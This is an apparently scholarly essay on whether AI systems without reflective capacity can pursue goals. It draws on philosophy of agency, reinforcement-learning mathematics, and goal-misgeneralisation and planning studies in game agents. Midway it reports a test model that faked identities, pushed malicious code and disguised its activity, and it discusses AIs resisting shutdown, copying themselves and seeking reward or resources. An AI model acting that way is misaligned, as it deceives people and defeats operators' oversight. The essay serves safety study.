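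DQN cannot judge whether points are worth having, so if Butlin is right that it has goals, something can have goals it cannot judge. But he means "goals" in a modest sense. He warns that his account doesn't cover what it is to have a goal in mind, or how goal-directed behaviour differs from habit. A program that has learned to fetch the key might keep fetching it for a while after the door has disappeared. DQN also had to train separately on each game, and lost its skill at one when it learned another. Goals of this kind fall well short of the coherent long-range goals in line 2 of the hopeful argument.

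Butlin concluded in 2022 that language models with only pretraining were not agents, because a model's guess at the next word has no effect on the text it sees next in training. But he thought their skill at prediction could be a crucial step towards agency. A chatbot that could predict how a person would answer and evaluate the resulting conversation might choose its words for their effects.

### Holding a project together

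Unlike fetching a key, developing a drug takes years. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains how people manage such long projects. Bratman argues that desires aren't enough, because a desire doesn't settle what a person will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants clean teeth and believes he needs a dentist to get them, but who won't set off until he forms an intention to go.

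One intention leads to others. The man rings the surgery, keeps Thursday morning free and arranges a lift. He doesn't have to work everything out on Monday, because a plan can start as an outline and gain detail as the day approaches. He also treats the plan as settled unless he learns something new, such as that the dentist is ill, so the friend giving him the lift can rely on him.

This takes a lot of thought, almost all of it about means. The man has to keep his plans consistent with one another and with what he believes, fill in the missing steps, and notice when enough has changed that he should reconsider. He doesn't have to ask whether clean teeth are worth having, and if he reopened that question every morning, he might never get to the dentist. **Planning works partly by leaving ends unexamined, so weak reflection could make a long-range goal more stable.** Bratman's *Reflection,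 Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) lists reflecting on our motives and forming plans as separate features of human agency.

Evaluation becomes harder to avoid when ends conflict. Suppose the appointment clashes with a daughter's school concert. Someone could choose between them without thinking about what is worthwhile, either by following a fixed ranking or by acting on the stronger desire, as Frankfurt's wanton does. But a ranking made in advance covers only the conflicts that somebody foresaw, and the stronger desire may change from day to day. The longer the drug designer works, the more often it will meet choices that its instructions don't cover, such as whether to sacrifice another hundred mice for a slightly safer compound. An optimist could reasonably expect its project to fail at such points, but that depends on how well the particular system copes, and the nature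 of planning doesn't guarantee it.

Other recent work also treats reflection as an addition to agency. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that systems can have to different degrees, from representing their surroundings and having goals to planning, learning and working without outside control. They mention self-reflection only afterwards, among the marks of more sophisticated agents. They count a sponge larva, which swims towards light and looks for a place to settle on a reef, as a low-level agent even though it cannot plan. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) treats the ability to have desires about one's desires as a further layer of agency.

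### The case for a higher bar

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that human action requires more. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that people are aware of their impulses and so have to decide whether to act on them. If a woman's strongest impulse simply carried her along, the movement would come from something in her, and not from her as a whole. She becomes the author of her movements by choosing them on a principle, and she chooses the end along with the movement. For example, she decides to take a train to Chicago in order to see her mother, and she has to find taking the train for that purpose worth doing.

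Korsgaard uses a student called Jeremy to show what happens without such government. Jeremy sits down to study for an exam, feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees a book in a shop window and goes inside, where he meets a friend who suggests a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home before the beer arrives, in too much pain to study. Each step made sense to him when he took it, but he finished nothing he started.

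Jeremy is probably the best philosophical support for line 2. His story suggests that a creature will abandon any purpose at the next distraction unless it can stand back from its impulses and give one of them authority. But something other than reflection may give an impulse that authority. Korsgaard discusses Plato's tyrant, whose entire soul serves a single obsession. She thinks the tyrant fails at self-government, but the distractions that derailed Jeremy would not have stopped him from pursuing his obsession.

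Korsgaard also accepts that other animals act. An animal's instincts settle how it responds to what it perceives, so its movements are its own even though it cannot choose the principles behind them. People need to make their own principles because self-awareness has weakened instinct's control over them. A system that never steps back from its impulses doesn't have this need. If training gives it settled ways of responding, as instinct does for a spider, it may pursue its ends consistently without ever choosing them.

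Korsgaard's critics object that if acting well means governing yourself, a person who acts badly seems hardly to have acted, and so is hard to hold responsible. She replies that actions can be defective, just as a house with a leaking roof is a bad house but still a house. If so, a system that fell short of her standard might still act, but defectively.

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros draw on theories that connect mind with life to propose a different standard for agency, with three conditions.

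- *Individuality*: the system produces and maintains itself.
- *Normativity*: what it needs to keep existing determines what counts as success or failure for it.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, which it regulates according to those needs.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, and this makes sugar good for it. A language model does not produce itself or generate its own goals, and it only partly meets the third condition because it needs a prompt to start. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore conclude that it is an automaton. It performs "operations", whose purpose comes from outside, rather than the "actions" of an agent. They acknowledge that language models would easily count as agents if a mind were anything that draws inferences from representations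 of the world, but they find that standard too generous.

Whether or not they are right, their account, like Heylighen's, doesn't support the idea that agency requires reflection on values. By their standard, a machine could write excellent moral philosophy and still not be an agent, because it doesn't maintain itself.

Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Engineers give models similar aids, such as stored summaries and written plans. Leonard spends the film hunting the man he believes killed his wife, and Barandiaran and Almendros don't intend the comparison to be reassuring. They say that automata can carry out complex operations in the real world without human supervision, and that language models can give commands to themselves and to one another. They also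 criticise people who assume that the risks will fade once everyone sees that these systems are "stupid machines".

### Autonomy is something else

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "autonomous", which engineers and philosophers use differently. Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, notes that engineers call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human guidance. A self-driving car chooses its route and an autonomous weapon chooses its targets, but someone else has set the purpose of each. Philosophers since Kant have used the word to mean the ability to choose one's own goals or principles, which Totschnig calls *full autonomy*.

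The weapon lacks full autonomy, but it can pursue a man who runs. A system can therefore be a capable agent without being able to set its own final goal. Deutsch demands full autonomy when he says a thinking machine must choose its own motivations, and much of what Korsgaard asks of people is also full autonomy. An AI that is weak at philosophy would probably lack full autonomy or use it badly, but the hopeful argument works only if the AI lacks agency.

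Full autonomy might not make an AI safer, because an AI that could escape a bad final goal could also abandon a good one. Totschnig thinks that arguments like Häggström's, which conclude that an AI would keep its final goal, rely on doubtful assumptions about goals. He thinks an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself might well change its final goal, but he asks how confident we could be that the new goal would include respect for human beings.

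### What an operator would have to worry about

Suppose the drug designer's operator decides to shut the system down before it has finished. To resist, the system would have to predict the shutdown, choose actions that make it less likely, and be able to carry them out. It would need much the same abilities to gather extra money or computing power. It would not have to maintain a membrane, be the author of its ends or have desires about its desires. If it copied itself to another company's servers, the operator would have to find the copy to complete the shutdown, even though Barandiaran and Almendros could call the copying an operation and not an action.

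Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, similarly argues that what a thing does can have legal consequences even if the thing does not meet the demanding conditions for moral agency. Fourie cites a report from the UK's AI Security Institute on a cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had not yet released. While pursuing the goal of the test, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several fake identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie calls this only anecdotal evidence that AI systems form instrumental goals. But the maintainer would face much the same risk whether or not the model had second-order volitions.

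Even Butlin's undemanding definition leaves out some systems that an operator should worry about. He considers a program trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement-learning agent does. He denies that the copy is an agent, because its training rewarded it for matching the original's outputs regardless of what those outputs led to. He may be right about agency, but if the original would disable its off switch, a perfect copy would too. The system's history matters to the operator mainly as evidence of how it will behave in untested situations.

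The optimist can still take something from Frankfurt, who describes a third addict, one who is delighted with his addiction and would take steps to renew the craving if it began to fade. A machine like this addict would defend its goal for the goal's own sake. A wanton might also protect its goal, but only as a means to achieving it, as in Bostrom's goal-content integrity. Whether it does depends on how far ahead its desires reach. A wanton addict who wants only his next dose has no reason to refuse a clinic's offer to cure him tomorrow, but one who wants to be sure of a supply for the coming year will avoid the clinic.

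## How does training on tasks produce the pursuit of goals?

Whether a wanton addict resists a cure depends on how far into the future his desires extend. In reinforcement learning, developers strongly influence how distant the results a system pursues are by deciding what earns reward and how much a delayed reward counts. They can do this without giving the system any reason to think those results are worth having.

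### The rule that changes behaviour

A system's *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, an action is the next fragment of text, and the policy is the probability the network gives each possible fragment. The policy depends on the network's internal numbers, its *parameters*, θ. The *return*, G, is the total reward that follows an action before the episode ends.

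Training has to change θ so that the policy earns more. The simplest way of doing this comes from the computer scientist Ronald Williams. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of methods that he called REINFORCE. After the system takes action a in situation s, the parameters change by

Δθ = α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

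Here α is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the change, and b is the *baseline*, usually an estimate of the expected return. The last factor, the gradient of the action's log-probability, gives the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely in that situation. The parameters move in that direction if the return exceeded the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it fell short.

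Williams proved that the average change points in a direction that increases expected reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the method needs no model of how the world works, because the terms for how the surroundings respond to an action don't depend on the parameters being trained, θ, and so drop out of the calculation.

The same derivation leads to the methods developers use to train language models. In one of them, GRPO, the model attempts a problem several times, and the baseline is the average reward of those attempts. If two of eight attempts at a coding problem pass the tests, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the steps in the two successes more likely and the steps in the six failures less likely.

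*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the basic training rule, in its simplest form, reinforces every action in an episode in proportion to the same return. If a robot whistles while solving a problem, training makes whistling more likely too. Over thousands of episodes this effect mostly disappears, because the robot whistles just as often when it fails. Training lastingly reinforces whatever helps the robot succeed, along with anything that regularly accompanies success.

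### A locked door

Suppose an agent meets a locked door. It can give up, which earns a reward of 0, or fetch the key from a hook down the corridor, which earns a reward of 1. At first it fetches the key one time in ten. A single parameter, θ, sets this probability through the *sigmoid function*, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which turns any number into a probability. When p is 0.1, θ is about −2.2.

For this policy, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p when the agent fetches the key and −p when it gives up. Let the learning rate be 1 and the baseline 0. The agent gives up in nine attempts out of ten, and θ doesn't change because the return is 0. In the tenth, it fetches the key for a return of 1, and θ rises by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9, which takes p from 0.10 to 0.21. The average change in θ per attempt is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or p(1 − p) in general.

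If every attempt produced the average change, p would reach 0.5 after about 13 attempts and 0.9 after about 27. These figures treat the change as continuous, with dθ/dt = p(1 − p), so the number of attempts needed to get from θ₀ to θ₁ is the increase in 2θ + e^θ − e^−θ between them. Adding up the average changes one attempt at a time gives 14 and 27. A real run would move in jumps and might take much longer.

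A baseline spreads the learning over more attempts without changing the average update to θ. If b is 0.1, the agent's average reward at the start, fetching the key raises θ by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Giving up earns less than b, so it also raises θ, by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The average update is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, which is 0.09 again.

The starting point matters much more. An agent that never fetches the key gets no reward, so training has nothing to strengthen. If it fetched the key one time in a thousand, it would need about 1,000 average changes, instead of 13, to fetch it half the time. Pretraining helps partly because a model that has read thousands of stories about locked doors is likely to look for a key quite early.

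**The calculation would be the same whether the door led to a pharmacy, an armoury or an empty cupboard.** No term in the rule depends on whether the goal is worth having. This supports the third point in the reply to the hopeful argument, that nothing in the training process requires a system to examine its goals.

But the rule's lack of a term for reflection doesn't show that a system can learn every task without examining its ends. Natural selection has no term for wings, yet it produced them because they helped animals survive. If only systems that reflect on their values could do long tasks, training would either reinforce reflection or fail to produce systems that can do those tasks. An optimist can therefore accept all of the mathematics, but still has to explain how asking whether a task is worth doing, such as opening a door, would help a system do it.

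### How far ahead training reaches

Developers often discount later rewards, as in the rule for DQN. They multiply a reward by the *discount factor*, γ, once for each step of delay. In the definition that *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses, the return from step t is

G = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

and the sum runs to the end of the episode. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37 of its full value. If γ is 0.9, it counts for about 0.00003, and training hardly registers it.

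Suppose an agent has time either to pick up a coin worth 0.5 at its feet or to take the 100 steps needed to open a door, which earns 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the door is worth 0.37, so training favours the coin. At 0.999, the door is worth 0.90, so training favours the door. The agent becomes patient because an engineer changed the discount factor, rather than by thinking about whether patience pays, as a person might.

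Discounting can also discourage reflection. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that wondered for 50 steps whether to open the door, and only then went to fetch the key, would lose about 40% of its return. Training would make such reflection rarer unless it improved the agent's results in some other way.

When the discount factor γ is 1, a reward counts the same however late it arrives, so training reinforces actions from the whole episode. If a drug-designing system earns its reward after a month of laboratory work, that reward reinforces what it did on the first day. The signal is weak, since a single score has to cover thousands of actions. Anything that happens after the episode earns no reward, though a system might still come to have goals that extend beyond it.

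### Does the agent want reward?

Textbooks often describe reward as the agent's goal. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) says that the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes a stronger statement from the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, that the agent is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives".

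Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this confuses what shapes an agent with what the agent pursues. In the policy-gradient rule, reward is a multiplier that determines how much the parameters change after the agent acts, and the agent need not have any concept of reward.

Turner gives the example of a man who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in his brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led him to eat it: the shop is nearby, the company will be fun, the slice in front of him is his. Few of these thoughts are about reward, so he mostly ends up caring about pizza and friends. Similarly, if a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the presses strengthen whatever the robot uses to spot rubbish and find the bin. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but its training has given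 it no particular reason to.

Turner argues that selecting for systems that earn a lot of reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always goes with reward. If the target is the only red object in the room, training also favours systems that head for red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people want other things.

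He has since become less confident, and in 2025 he rated the pursuit of reward as more likely than he had in 2022. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about AIs that pursue reward, so thoughts about reward may be among those that reinforcement learning strengthens.

Some tasks also favour agents that pursue reward directly. Suppose an agent faces two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarding lever changes from time to time. An agent that always prefers the left lever won't earn much. An agent does best if it tracks which lever has given rewards recently and switches after a run of failures. Such an agent is pursuing reward in a fairly literal sense, even though it learned to do so under the same rule as the others.

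So Turner's argument shows that reward doesn't have to become the goal, though it still could. Whether it does makes little difference to the hopeful argument, because a system that pursues open doors is as much an agent as one that pursues reward. It matters far more for predicting what the system will do. Each of the agents below would earn full reward as long as the door is locked and the key hangs on its hook.

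| What drives the agent | The key is in a drawer | The door is already open | The agent can alter its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of walking to the hook | Finds the hook empty and stops | Walks to the hook anyway | Takes no notice |
| Wanting keys | Searches until it finds the key | Takes the key anyway | Takes no notice |
| Wanting to get through the door | Searches, or forces the lock | Walks through | Takes no notice, unless this would help |
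| Wanting reward | Searches, if opening the door still pays | Walks through, if that pays | Alters the score |

The *behavioural selection model* from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is based on the principle that we should expect an AI to have whatever motivations produce behaviour that causes training to select those motivations. All four agents fit this description. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds to the list systems that want reinforcement for each individual action and systems that want people to deploy them.

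*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes later, depending on the motivation behind it. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation might change an AI's motivations. That omission probably matters less for an AI that is weak at philosophy. If an AI never reconsiders its goals, it has one fewer way to depart from those it got in training, so its training may predict its later behaviour better than a more reflective AI's would.

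### Habits or a search over outcomes

The first agent in the table hardly pursues anything. Whether training produces a habit like this one or a search over outcomes depends largely on how much the tasks vary. An agent that always tries the same hook earns as much reward as one that searches if the key always hangs there. But when the key is equally likely to be in any of ten places, the agent that always tries the hook earns 0.1 on average, and one that looks until it finds the key earns close to 1.

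Training could also produce a longer habit, such as checking the hook, then the mat, then the drawer. But ten hiding places, ten kinds of lock and ten things that might block the corridor make 1,000 combinations. An agent that can predict the results of its actions may handle most of them with one method.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define what such an agent does. It *plans towards internally represented goals* if it meets these conditions:

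1. It represents outcomes that its behaviour could influence.
2. It also represents its own forecasts of what different plans would bring about.
3. Its choices consistently depend on both: it acts in whatever way it expects to produce certain favoured outcomes, which are its goals.

A single neural network could do all this without a separate part for planning, and it could meet the definition without examining why it favours those outcomes. Ngo and colleagues regard it as an open question how far existing systems fit the definition, although they cite early signs of such planning in trained game-playing systems. They expect more of it because planning is often an efficient way to use limited data.

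Training can also make a system's choices more consistent. An agent with one habit of unlocking a door and another of locking it again would keep undoing its own work, and training would weaken one of the habits. The reward itself is a consistent standard. Abel and colleagues describe a proof that a standard reward function can express a set of preferences only if the preferences obey five axioms. One axiom, *completeness*, requires that any two experiences can be ranked, even ones as different as a walk on the beach and breakfast. Developers who write a reward function therefore rank everything it covers, even if they haven't thought about how the values compare.

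The agent's own dispositions needn't be as orderly, because training removes only those conflicts that cost reward on the training tasks. The drug designer's training, for example, would reward a stable trade-off between potency and toxicity, but not a consistent view of whose illnesses matter most. **Training can supply a kind of coherence without reflection, but only as far as the tasks demand it.**

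### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that long tasks require a lot of goal pursuit. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he says that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about feelings or inner workings. People might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples, for example, if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

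His argument runs as follows.

1. A long task in a large and surprising world throws up obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that picked a new target at each obstacle would rarely finish.
3. So a system that reliably finishes long tasks keeps returning to the same target after each obstacle.
4. That is wanting in the behaviourist sense.

In one of Korsgaard's examples, a student named Jeremy sits down to study but doesn't stick to it and ends up in a bar. Training that rewards only finished work would tend to weed out AI systems that drift in this way, and systems could get better at finishing tasks without gaining the kind of self-government Korsgaard describes.

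Soares adds that the target may not be the one the developers intended, just as evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people invented birth control. He also thinks a system skilled at getting past obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Critics of the essay replied that wanting in this sense is too weak to support that worry. A language model asked how to get into a locked car will suggest a way round each difficulty, and it will do just as well if asked how to keep thieves out. Its skill at working out which actions lead to which results is not tied to either goal. If a new instruction gives the system a new aim, the user controls what it "wants", but arguments about dangerous AI depend on people being unable to control this.

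One answer is that nobody can ask for a complete plan at the start. Even in chess, the possible replies multiply so fast that something has to keep reasoning as the game goes on. But the critics can accept this and have the model answer, at every step, what should come next given what has happened. The goal is then stated in the instructions, and the system as a whole pursues it, although the model inside may not.

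They also point out that developers don't have to reward the distant result. In a six-month project, a person could rate how promising each hour's work seems. The system might then learn to produce work that looks promising to the rater, which is a much shorter-term goal.

The critics seem right that Soares overstates his case when he says that imagining success on long tasks without wanting things is close to a contradiction. But one of them allowed that their reassurance would no longer hold if most of an agent's power came from heavy reinforcement learning, rather than from imitating people or from the engineering around the model. The reassurance also requires developers to keep to short-range ratings, and their choice will depend partly on how practical each kind of rating is. Hourly ratings take a great deal of human time, but scoring only finished six-month projects yields very few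 scores to learn from.

The objection supports the hope that AI systems will remain easy to redirect, but not the claim that weakness at philosophy is what keeps them that way. A model that takes its aim from its instructions would do so whether its views on ethics were profound or silly. Another reply, from a review beneath Soares's essay, has the same limit. A system could have both the goal of finishing a long task and the goal of acting with integrity, and the second could prevail when they conflict. Training might strengthen both goals without the system ever thinking about how to rank them.

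### How far a learned goal would extend

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann think that capable systems will probably learn *broadly scoped* goals, which apply in a wide range of situations. Their main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in French, so it had apparently learned something more general than following instructions in English. "Follow instructions" may even be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English", because the second has an extra condition. They suggest that later systems might extend their goals in the same way to longer periods and more ambitious methods, much as people who evolved to want their neighbours' approval now seek it from millions of strangers.

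This stretches the evidence a long way. Moving from English to French is a much smaller step than going from an afternoon's work to a plan that takes years, and InstructGPT carried over obedience, which its developers wanted. Ngo and colleagues themselves call for caution because many of their concepts remain abstract or informal.

Training could also produce goals that developers don't want. If people reward answers that agree with their own false beliefs, a system may learn to be convincing instead of truthful. It may learn to pursue the feedback itself, such as the number that a supervisor records. Or it may learn to pursue something that merely tends to accompany success. Money and computing power are useful for many tasks, so training could repeatedly reinforce acquiring them, until the system seeks them even where they are no use. In a small experiment, agents that had learned to open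 boxes with keys went on collecting keys after they had more than they needed.

They distinguish errors in prediction from errors in scoring, which matters for an AI that is good at science. Suppose a system has one learned part that predicts the outcomes of its actions and another that scores those outcomes. If the predictions are poor, the system does its tasks badly, and better predictions help. If the scoring is biased, better predictions can make matters worse, because the system becomes more effective at reaching the wrong outcomes. A philosophically limited AI could easily combine improving predictions with biased scoring, since its science would keep improving its predictions while it would struggle to notice anything wrong with its scoring.

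## What have agents with no capacity for reflection been shown to do?

Language models are a poor test of whether pursuing goals requires philosophy, because their training data contains so much of it. A small network trained only on a video game has no language, and its designers gave it no means of describing or doubting its own goals. If such a network plans ahead or competently pursues a target, reflection on values can't be what made that possible.

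### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Playing well requires looking ahead, because the player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban-playing network called DRC. It is *model-free*: its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game works, and it learned by reinforcement over 250 million steps of play. Other researchers had noticed that such networks solve more puzzles if they are made to stand still for a few steps first. This could be because they use the extra steps to plan, but a large stock of learned habits might have the same effect, so Bush and colleagues examined the network's internals.

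The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. To find such sequences, they used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had computed much of the answer before the agent moved.

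When the researchers drew the probes' answers on the board as arrows, the arrows usually joined into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles an obvious but blocked route appeared first, then a longer one that worked replaced it. If the agent had to wait five steps, the arrows became better predictions of what it did next.

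A probe can pick up a pattern that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the patterns. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. Then they added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, compared with when they added random patterns of similar size.

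| Layer altered | Agent's own path: probe's pattern | Agent's own path: random pattern | Box's route: probe's pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with the random patterns varied widely, so the gaps are less precise than they look. But the agent still solved these levels by a worse route that the researchers had chosen, and this is hard to explain unless the patterns guide its moves.

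*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes another network of the same design. Its memory consists of 96 grids of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will later leave that square in a certain direction. Erasing the contents of these 59 grids cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The connections between the grids extend a route one square at a time. When a route runs into a wall, they pass a negative signal back along it until the route disappears. The researchers found the same mechanism in four more networks.

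Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They also found a small mismatch between what it learned and what its training rewarded. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, but the numbers in the grids don't represent route length. The network tends to take shorter routes only because they connect to the target sooner.

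The Sokoban network can choose means and abandon a failing plan, which are two of the four abilities called reflection. It plans even though the researchers found nothing in it that could question whether boxes belong on targets.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) describes an unusual kind of replication. Du and Chung gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans, without giving them the 2025 paper or web access. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of the paper's 11 main findings, but not the finding that the network plans from both ends. This adds only a little support, because Chung worked on both papers and the agents' language models may have been trained on the 2025 paper. The larger uncertainty is whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Bush and colleagues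 found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in one other type of network, but they leave that question open.

### The coin that moved

The Sokoban network pursues the target its designers intended. The best-known example of an agent that pursues a different target comes from CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

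It is hard to measure how often this happens, because an agent running right will bump into many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, and they think the agent did slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline and found that their agent missed the coin less often than one that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced what it did.

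The failure is easy to fix in CoinRun if the designers know about it. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got the same agent to find coins anywhere in a level by scattering them over the rightmost 20% during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that the failure recurs in simple grid worlds under standard training, which maximises average reward and so gives little weight to mistakes on rare levels. Training worked better, though not perfectly, when it focused on *regret*, the gap between the reward the agent got on a level and the most it could have got there. In every case people made the correction by changing the training, and the agent had no way of noticing that it had the wrong target.

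### Did it have a target at all?

Perhaps the CoinRun agent had no goal and had only learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested a related idea by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going. So it was not aiming for the wall, and saying that it wanted to "reach the end of the level" may overstate what it had learned. Armstrong and colleagues show their agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

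The agent also had a second part, the *critic*, which estimates future reward during training. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, whether or not there was a coin. The part that chose actions sent the agent past those positions, and neither part had learned to treat the coin as the goal. This mismatch gives some support to optimists who expect unreflective systems to be incoherent, but the agent could still run the course.

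Researchers could test whether an agent has a goal of reaching the right-hand end or only a habit of moving right by building a level with a dead end, where the agent has to go back to the left to find a way round. An agent with the goal would turn back, while one with only the habit would stay stuck. Researchers could also look for a representation of a destination inside the network, as in the Sokoban work, and see whether changing it sent the agent somewhere else.

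Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes close to the dead-end test. They trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, then moved the cheese. The mouse went to the corner anyway. Each maze was new, and the route to the corner often led down or left first, so a habit of moving in one direction would not have worked. "It was heading for the corner" therefore describes the mouse better than "it was heading for the end" describes the CoinRun agent.

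Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test of whether a path came from an *agent* pursuing some reward or a *device* following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading efficiently to the goal's old location. The probability was only 0.0674 for a path that repeated a memorised sequence of moves and went astray when the starting point changed. But the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger worlds, so nobody settled the CoinRun question this way.

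They add that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The Sokoban network plans, but towards the intended target. The CoinRun agent misses the intended target, but there is no evidence that it plans. An agent that planned towards an unintended target would worry an operator more than either of these. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Hadshar called the known examples of goal misgeneralisation "sparse, open to interpretation, and not in themselves harmful". Researchers have since produced many more examples, but the behaviour of the game-playing agents is still open to interpretation and not in itself harmful.

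### Goals in the eye of the observer

Some researchers doubt that better experiments could ever settle whether such an agent has a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a system can be seen as optimising a goal. A mouse that heads steadily for the cheese scores high because assuming it is after cheese predicts its moves well, while a mouse that wanders at random scores low. The agent-or-device test is similar. Xu and Rivera (2024) explain in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that that test rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, roughly the view that whether a system is a goal-directed agent is only a matter of how well that description fits its behaviour.

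Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They give the example of a mouse in a maze, which might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Its behavior fits all three, and it is always possible to draw finer distinctions. They don't think that looking inside a network helps much, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different means. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

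This result doesn't undermine the Sokoban findings. Rajcic and Søgaard looked for a signature of a goal that many separate networks would share, while Bush and colleagues read a single network's activity as it played and checked their reading by changing what it did next.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether something counts as an agent depends on choices an observer makes, such as where to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings. An observer could treat the drug designer as the language model alone, or as the model together with its memory, its budget and the laboratory, and that choice may well change whether it counts as an agent.

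If "agent" is only an observer's description, the optimist gains little, because "tool" is one too. The conclusion that an AI weak at philosophy would stay a tool then depends on the observer as much as the reply's conclusion does. The mouse still ends up in the corner, and its owner can predict this by supposing that it wants to be there, whether or not philosophers would accept that supposition.

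### Preferences nobody trained

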